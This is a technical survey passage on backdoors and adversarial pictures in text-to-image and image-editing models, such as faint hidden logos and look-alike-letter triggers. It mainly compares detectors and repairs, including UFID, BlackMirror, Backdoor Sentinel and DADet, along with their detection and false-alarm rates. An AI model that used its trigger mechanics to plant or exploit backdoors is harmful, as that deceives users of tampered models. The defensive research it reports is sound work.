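A backdoor can harm someone through a downloaded picture only if that person uses the tampered editing model on a picture containing the trigger. An attacker can publish both, but has little control over whether anyone uses them together. If a picture is made to mislead an ordinary editing model, the person only has to choose that picture.

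Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, hid faint logos in pictures and then edited the pictures with commercial models from Google and OpenAI that nobody had tampered with. In one test, a Mercedes-Benz logo differed from a plain background by only 2 levels out of 255. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to add a car, the logo appeared on the car in 45% of cases, but it appeared in only 4% of cases when the model was asked for a bag. The effect also became rare when the original picture was complex, because other detail made the faint logo less prominent.

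The experiments tested two ways such a picture might reach a user. When an image service secretly added logos to its pictures, visible logos appeared in 44.4% of later edits, averaged over six logos. When a downloadable text-to-image model was fine-tuned to hide logos in everything it made, visible logos appeared in 32.2% of edits. The editor that makes the logo visible has not been tampered with, but a user would see the fault in its output and might blame it instead of the text-to-image model. Repainting the background before editing prevented the effect in about 90% of cases.

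Sun and colleagues describe the commercial editors as autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, so these rates may not apply to diffusion models. The rates are also well below the best watermark backdoor's 95.6%, as expected when nobody has trained the editor to respond to the pattern.

Chen, Dong and Xie showed in *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) that altered reference pictures can also mislead diffusion models with an untampered image-prompt adapter. Such a picture is an adversarial example, because the attacker changes only the picture and exploits how the adapter's image encoder already represents it. Replacing a suspect model with a trusted copy therefore protects a user from its backdoor but not from an adversarial picture.

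## Detecting and removing triggers

Detection relies on the side effects a backdoor has on generation, so it can help even without a trusted copy of the model for comparison. A customer of an online service can examine only captions and finished images. Someone who runs the model can also record its attention weights and noise predictions, and someone with access to the model's parameters can try to repair them.

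A detector's detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector that flagged 60% of all inputs at random would have a detection rate of 60%.

### Rewording the caption

The simplest defence changes the caption before the model receives it, to try to break the trigger. Lin and colleagues describe four versions: replacing words with synonyms, translating the caption into Spanish, replacing foreign look-alike letters with Latin ones, and randomly deleting, swapping or inserting characters. Replacing look-alike letters would turn Rickrolling's Cyrillic "o" back into a Latin one without changing the caption's meaning. The other three can alter the generated image even if the model has no backdoor.

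Rewording the prompt does not show the user whether the model was tampered with, and it works only against triggers that are particular strings of characters. Synonyms would not stop SemBD, whose trigger is a meaning, and rewording does not affect a trigger in a control map or an image.

### Similar images from altered captions

In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues add a random, unrelated phrase, such as "Iron Man", to the caption. They do this several times, generate an image from each version, and measure how similar the images are. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the score depends on the average cosine similarity over all pairs. The added phrases lead to different images when the caption is clean, but the images remain nearly identical if it contains a trigger for one fixed image. For triggers in the starting noise, Guan and colleagues add a little random noise instead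 of a phrase.

Guan and colleagues support this with a theorem that clean images remain more varied than triggered ones after the change. But the theorem assumes clean images are already more varied by a certain margin, so it adds little to the intuition. They acknowledge that the method works less well when the target images are as varied as clean ones. It could also give false alarms for clean captions that allow little variation, such as a request for a famous painting.

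In the UFID paper's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UFID detected 93–95% of captions with VillanDiffusion triggers and 72–77% of those with triggers from the personalisation attack. If half of the test captions were clean, the reported precision (the share of alarms that were correct) implies false-alarm rates of about 8–9% for VillanDiffusion and 23–28% for personalisation. On a small unconditional model, UFID raised the time per image from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds.

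### Comparing the image with the caption

A backdoor that swaps one object leaves most of the image free to vary, so similarity between generated images is a poor test for it. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a mismatch between the image and the caption that persists when other parts of the caption change.

Suppose a user asks for a dog beside an umbrella, and the image shows a cat, an umbrella and a tree. To check for a backdoor, a program uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt and a vision-language model to list the objects in the image several times. It keeps the image objects that appear in at least half of the lists and compares them with those in the prompt. The umbrella matches, the dog is missing, and the cat and the tree are new. The cat may come from a backdoor, but image models often add a tree that the prompt doesn't mention.

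To tell them apart, the program removes matched objects, here the umbrella, from the caption and generates new images. The trigger is still there, so a planted cat should keep appearing, while the tree should come and go. For each suspicious object, the vision-language model answers whether it is in each image, and the program converts the strengths of its "yes" and "no" answers, l_yes and l_no, into a score:

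s = exp(l_yes)/(exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

For a missing object, the score is 1 − s. The program averages each object's scores over five images and raises an alarm if any average exceeds 0.999. This threshold is strict because even four scores of 1 and one of 0.99 average 0.998, which is too low to raise an alarm. The same procedure checks for unexpected patches and styles.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested BlackMirror and UFID on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with triggers in half of the captions.

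| Attack | Target | UFID, detected | UFID, false alarms | BlackMirror, detected | BlackMirror, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 83% | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| Rickrolling | Whole caption | 100% | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Personalisation | Object | 74% | 52% | 96% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 67% | 38% | 86% | 10% |
| BadT2I | Object | 76% | 52% | 90% | 14% |
| BadT2I | Patch | 84% | 60% | 96% | 16% |
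| BadT2I | Style | 88% | 60% | 96% | 28% |
| Rickrolling | Style | 65% | 68% | 100% | 20% |
| Average | | 80% | 49% | 95% | 15% |

UFID did well only on the fixed image, the case that best fits its assumption. Its false-alarm rates for the other attacks are much higher than Guan and colleagues' results suggest, perhaps because the threshold was poorly suited to these captions. BlackMirror did better than UFID on every other attack. Its second stage is essential, since the average false-alarm rate without it was 93%.

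The text of the BlackMirror paper gives a false-alarm rate below 5% for object swaps, but its table gives 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit. These rates may also be based on few captions. The exact EvilEdit rate, 10.34%, is impossible with the 100 clean captions that the described set-up implies. Three false alarms in 29 captions would give that rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 26%.

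Each check requires five extra images and about three questions to the vision-language model on average. This is acceptable for investigating a suspicious caption, but checking every request to a busy service would take a lot of computation.

### Attention maps

A defender who can record the model's internal computations may not need extra images. The cross-attention weights for one caption token, laid out over the grid, form that token's attention map. In a normal image of a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog is.

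T2IShield, a detector from 2024, flags a prompt when the cross-attention maps of its tokens look alike. A trigger for one fixed image can make them look alike because the caption's words no longer correspond to separate parts of the picture. Lin and colleagues found that the maps merged under VillanDiffusion, which produced a fixed image, but stayed distinct under EvilEdit, which swapped one object for another. If a backdoor replaces a dog with a cat, for example, the rest of the caption still describes the scene, and the token "dog" still has a clear map, which now covers the cat. Lin and colleagues suggest that a finer test could look for such mismatches between a token and the object under its map.

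In Li, Xu and colleagues' tests, T2IShield detected 89% of VillanDiffusion's triggered captions, with a false-alarm rate of 27%. For EvilEdit and BadT2I's style backdoor, it flagged clean captions more often than triggered ones. It detected 43% of EvilEdit's triggered captions, with a false-alarm rate of 73%, and 4% of BadT2I's, with a false-alarm rate of 32%.

Another detector, NaviT2I, hides parts of the caption and measures how much the activity of the model's neurons changes in the first denoising step. In the same tests, it detected 85% of triggered captions on average, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. It raised fewer false alarms than BlackMirror but also detected fewer triggered captions, and it needs access to the model.

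### Noise predictions at neighbouring steps

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, measure how much the denoiser's noise prediction changes from one step to the next:

change at step t = average squared difference between ε_t and ε_(t−1)

Here ε_t is the prediction at step t. They found that the changes followed a regular pattern for clean captions but jumped suddenly at some steps for triggered ones. They attribute these jumps to the trigger forcing generation off its normal course.

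But a backdoor doesn't have to cause a jump. Suppose the fixed target is again y = 2, there is no guidance, and the sampler adds no fresh noise. At α_t = 0.6, σ_t = 0.8 and x_t = 5, the predicted noise is (5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 4.75. If the next step has α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the sampler moves to 0.8·2 + 0.6·4.75 = 4.45. The predicted noise there is (4.45 − 1.6)/0.6, which is still 4.75, so a perfectly learned fixed target would make the predictions unusually steady.

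Guidance could explain the jumps. It overshoots a fixed target, but the overshoot disappears once the noisy image begins to resemble that target, which quickly changes the guided prediction. Wang, Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the detector's accuracy fell sharply when the normal pattern came from images made at a guidance scale of 7.5 and the tested images used another scale. A defender therefore needs to measure the normal pattern separately for each scale.

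The baseline consists of the mean change μ_t and its standard deviation σ_c,t at each step, measured on 500 clean captions. The detector raises an alarm if the change at any checked step exceeds

μ_t + k_t·σ_c,t

where k_t ranges from 2.5, at steps where clean predictions vary a lot, to 6, where they are steady. Checking many steps requires caution. If each of 30 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of clean captions would set off at least one.

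The table gives each detector's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, measured as the share of all captions, clean and triggered, that it classified correctly. Random guessing would score 50% if half of the captions had triggers.

| Attack | T2IShield (better of two versions) | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 51.6% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
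| BadT2I, longer trigger | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| DreamBooth | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
| EvilEdit | 51.0% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |

Backdoor Sentinel has the highest accuracy in every row, but its 74.4% for EvilEdit is still poor. If half the test set was clean, its missed-trigger and false-alarm rates would add up to about 51%. On SDXL, its accuracy for EvilEdit was 66.4%. On Stable Diffusion 3, Wang, Gu and colleagues tested only BadT2I and compared noisy latents instead of noise predictions. Backdoor Sentinel's accuracy there was 77% for the one-token trigger and 85% for the longer one, while NaviT2I did no better than guessing.

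The method takes little computation, because the model produces the noise predictions anyway. A check took about 8 denoising steps on average, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID, which generates four complete images. The method also doesn't require the model's weights, so Wang, Gu and colleagues propose that a company could give an outside auditor its logs of noise predictions while keeping the model secret.

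### Marked pictures

The detectors for text-to-image models look for a problem with the caption, so they are of little use when the trigger is in a picture to be edited. Yu, Ding and colleagues, in *DADet*, developed a test for models that take a picture as their condition. They start generation from several different noise arrays, run only the first few steps, and calculate the estimate of the clean image that each run implies:

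P = (x_t − σ_t·ε_t)/α_t

A backdoor with one fixed target makes these estimates look like the target instead of the input picture. It also makes them look like each other, because a marked picture leads to the same estimate from any starting noise. Both effects appear early because a difference in the predicted noise is multiplied by σ_t/α_t in the estimate. This factor is about 5 at step 800 of 1,000, when the image is still mostly noise.

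If x_c is the input picture, n is the number of pixel values and P_i is the estimate from run i, the two measurements are

D = (1/n)·Σ ‖P_i − x_c‖²

H = Σ cos(P_i, P_j), over all pairs of runs

The detector raises an alarm if D·H exceeds a threshold, which Yu and colleagues set using 500 clean pictures. The backdoor test needs only two denoising steps per run, so three runs take six steps.

They tested an inpainting model on MS-COCO pictures with three attacks: Li, Ma and Cheng's faint patterns, and versions of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion with a visible mark. The detection rate was at least 99%, the lowest precision was 97%, and the F1 score, which combines the two, was 98–100%. If half of the test pictures were clean, 97% precision corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

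DADet also detects adversarial pictures, which mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Its F1 score was 97–99% for models that produce variations of a picture and 84–97% for inpainting. At 84%, again assuming that half of the pictures were clean, DADet would wrongly flag about 17% of the clean ones.

The high scores for backdoors come from a favourable case, in which the targets were fixed pictures of a hat or a cat and a correctly filled-in photograph looks much like the input. An editor asked to turn a photograph into a painting should produce something different from the input, so D would be large even without a backdoor. A ControlNet's edge map is an even worse reference, because a normal photograph looks nothing like a line drawing. Comparing the estimates with each other might still expose the fixed NSFW picture in Lapid and Dubin's attack, but a target that varied with the caption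 would be harder to find.

### When triggers are rare

In these tests, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and put triggers in a large share of the inputs. Triggered requests may be extremely rare in ordinary use, in which case most alarms from even a very good detector would be false.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 contain a trigger and 99 of these set off an alarm. The other 999,900 are clean, and 1% of them, or 9,999, also set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are correct is

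99/(99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

or about 1 in 100. With BlackMirror's average rates of 95% and 15%, only about 1 alarm in 1,600 would be correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Tests with a few hundred clean inputs can't establish a rate that low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

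An alarm can still be useful if it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If a second detector had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Real detectors might be less independent, since an unusual clean caption could set off both. Comparing the output with that of a trusted model, where one exists, would give better evidence.

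### Recovering a trigger from the weights

A defender who has the model's weights can search for a trigger instead of waiting for someone to use it. This has worked best for triggers in the starting noise, which are arrays of continuous numbers, so a program can start with a guess and improve it by following gradients. A caption trigger is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed gradually in the same way.

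Lin and colleagues describe three methods of this kind. The first, Elijah, is based on how a noise trigger shifts the average of the starting noise and how the backdoored model carries that shift through the denoising steps. It searches for a pattern that produces such a persistent shift, uses the pattern to check whether the model has a backdoor, and then trains the model to stop responding to it. TERD first estimates the trigger from random noise, then refines the estimate by running several denoising steps. It tests both models and individual inputs by measuring how far the result departs from ordinary noise. Diff-Cleanse also recovers the trigger, but repairs the model by removing neurons linked to it.

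In Guan and colleagues' comparison, TERD identified triggered noise from BadDiffusion and TrojDiff without error on two small-image datasets. UFID, which had no access to the weights, detected 89–95%. Yu and colleagues found that Elijah detected 96–100% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10, with a precision of at least 98%. They also adapted DADet to unconditional models by using only the similarity between estimates, with about the same results.

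These successes don't carry over to triggers in a condition. A trigger in a caption or an input picture doesn't change the distribution of the starting noise, so Elijah has no shift to find. Yu and colleagues make the same point about DisDet, which checks whether the starting noise has the statistics of Gaussian noise.

### Repairing a text-to-image model

After T2IShield finds a trigger token in a caption, it edits the model so that the token has the same effect as an empty string. This can work for a made-up word, which has no proper meaning to restore, but it is the wrong repair for an ordinary phrase. Wang, Gu and colleagues give the example of an EvilEdit backdoor that makes the model generate a zebra when the prompt says "beautiful dog". Making the phrase meaningless stops the model from generating the zebra, but the model still doesn't generate a dog as the prompt asks.

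Their own repair needs one triggered caption that a detector has found, but not the exact trigger within it. A language model adds details to the caption, such as other objects or a style, to make 100 longer versions that still contain the trigger. The suspect model and a reference model each generate images from these versions. The repair then trains the suspect model mainly at the denoising steps where its noise predictions had jumped, and minimises

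‖ε_θ(r_t, t, c) − ε‖² + λ·cos(ε_θ(r_t, t, c), ε_θ(b_t, t, c))

Here c is a triggered caption, and r_t and b_t are the noisy versions of the reference model's image and the backdoored image. The first term is ordinary noise prediction, with the correct image as the target for a triggered caption. Zhai and colleagues had already found that clean pairs containing the trigger quickly remove a BadT2I backdoor. The second term pushes the predictions for the correct and backdoored images apart.

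The table compares this repair with UCE, a method that edits the cross-attention weights to erase the meaning of a phrase. FID is measured on clean captions.

| Attack | Success before repair | Success after UCE | Success after Backdoor Sentinel | FID before repair | FID after UCE | FID after Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | 39.3 | 128.5 | 43.5 |
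| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 0.6% | 4% | 36.3 | 112.4 | 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 91.4% | 2% | 54.8 | 73.3 | 35.1 |

UCE stopped three of the four backdoors, but in two of those cases it badly damaged clean images. Backdoor Sentinel nearly eliminated all four. The average FID hardly changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, because image quality fell for three of the backdoors but improved greatly for DreamBooth, where the attack itself had damaged the model. With the first loss term alone, the backdoors' average success rate was still 39% after the same amount of training.

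The repair took about three minutes on one data-centre graphics card. It requires a reference model that behaves normally on the triggered caption. Wang, Gu and colleagues used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, even to repair SDXL. A company would repair its own model rather than switch to the reference model if it wanted to keep abilities it had added through training. The repair starts from one detected caption, so it may not remove a second backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

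### Checking the file

Some backdoors are easier to find by checking where a file came from. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. If the original developer publishes the hash, a user can check that a copy from another site is identical. A digital signature also ties the file to whoever holds the signing key. Either check would reveal that someone had replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder, added an entry to its dictionary or edited its cross-attention matrices before republishing the model.

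A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher released. If the publisher planted a backdoor, or unknowingly trained on poisoned captions, the backdoored file will still match the official hash. Checking hashes also doesn't help with a stranger's LoRA file or ControlNet that has no official version.

Some model formats can contain program instructions that run when a user opens the file. Scanning the file for malicious code may find these instructions, but it isn't designed to find a backdoor, which consists of ordinary weights and can be present in a file that contains only numbers.

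To look for a backdoor, a hosting site would have to test an uploaded model's behaviour, and most of the detectors here can't do that. UFID, BlackMirror, T2IShield, Backdoor Sentinel and DADet judge individual captions or pictures, so they have nothing to detect if the site's test inputs don't contain the trigger. Elijah and TERD can examine a model without a triggered input, but they search for triggers in the starting noise.
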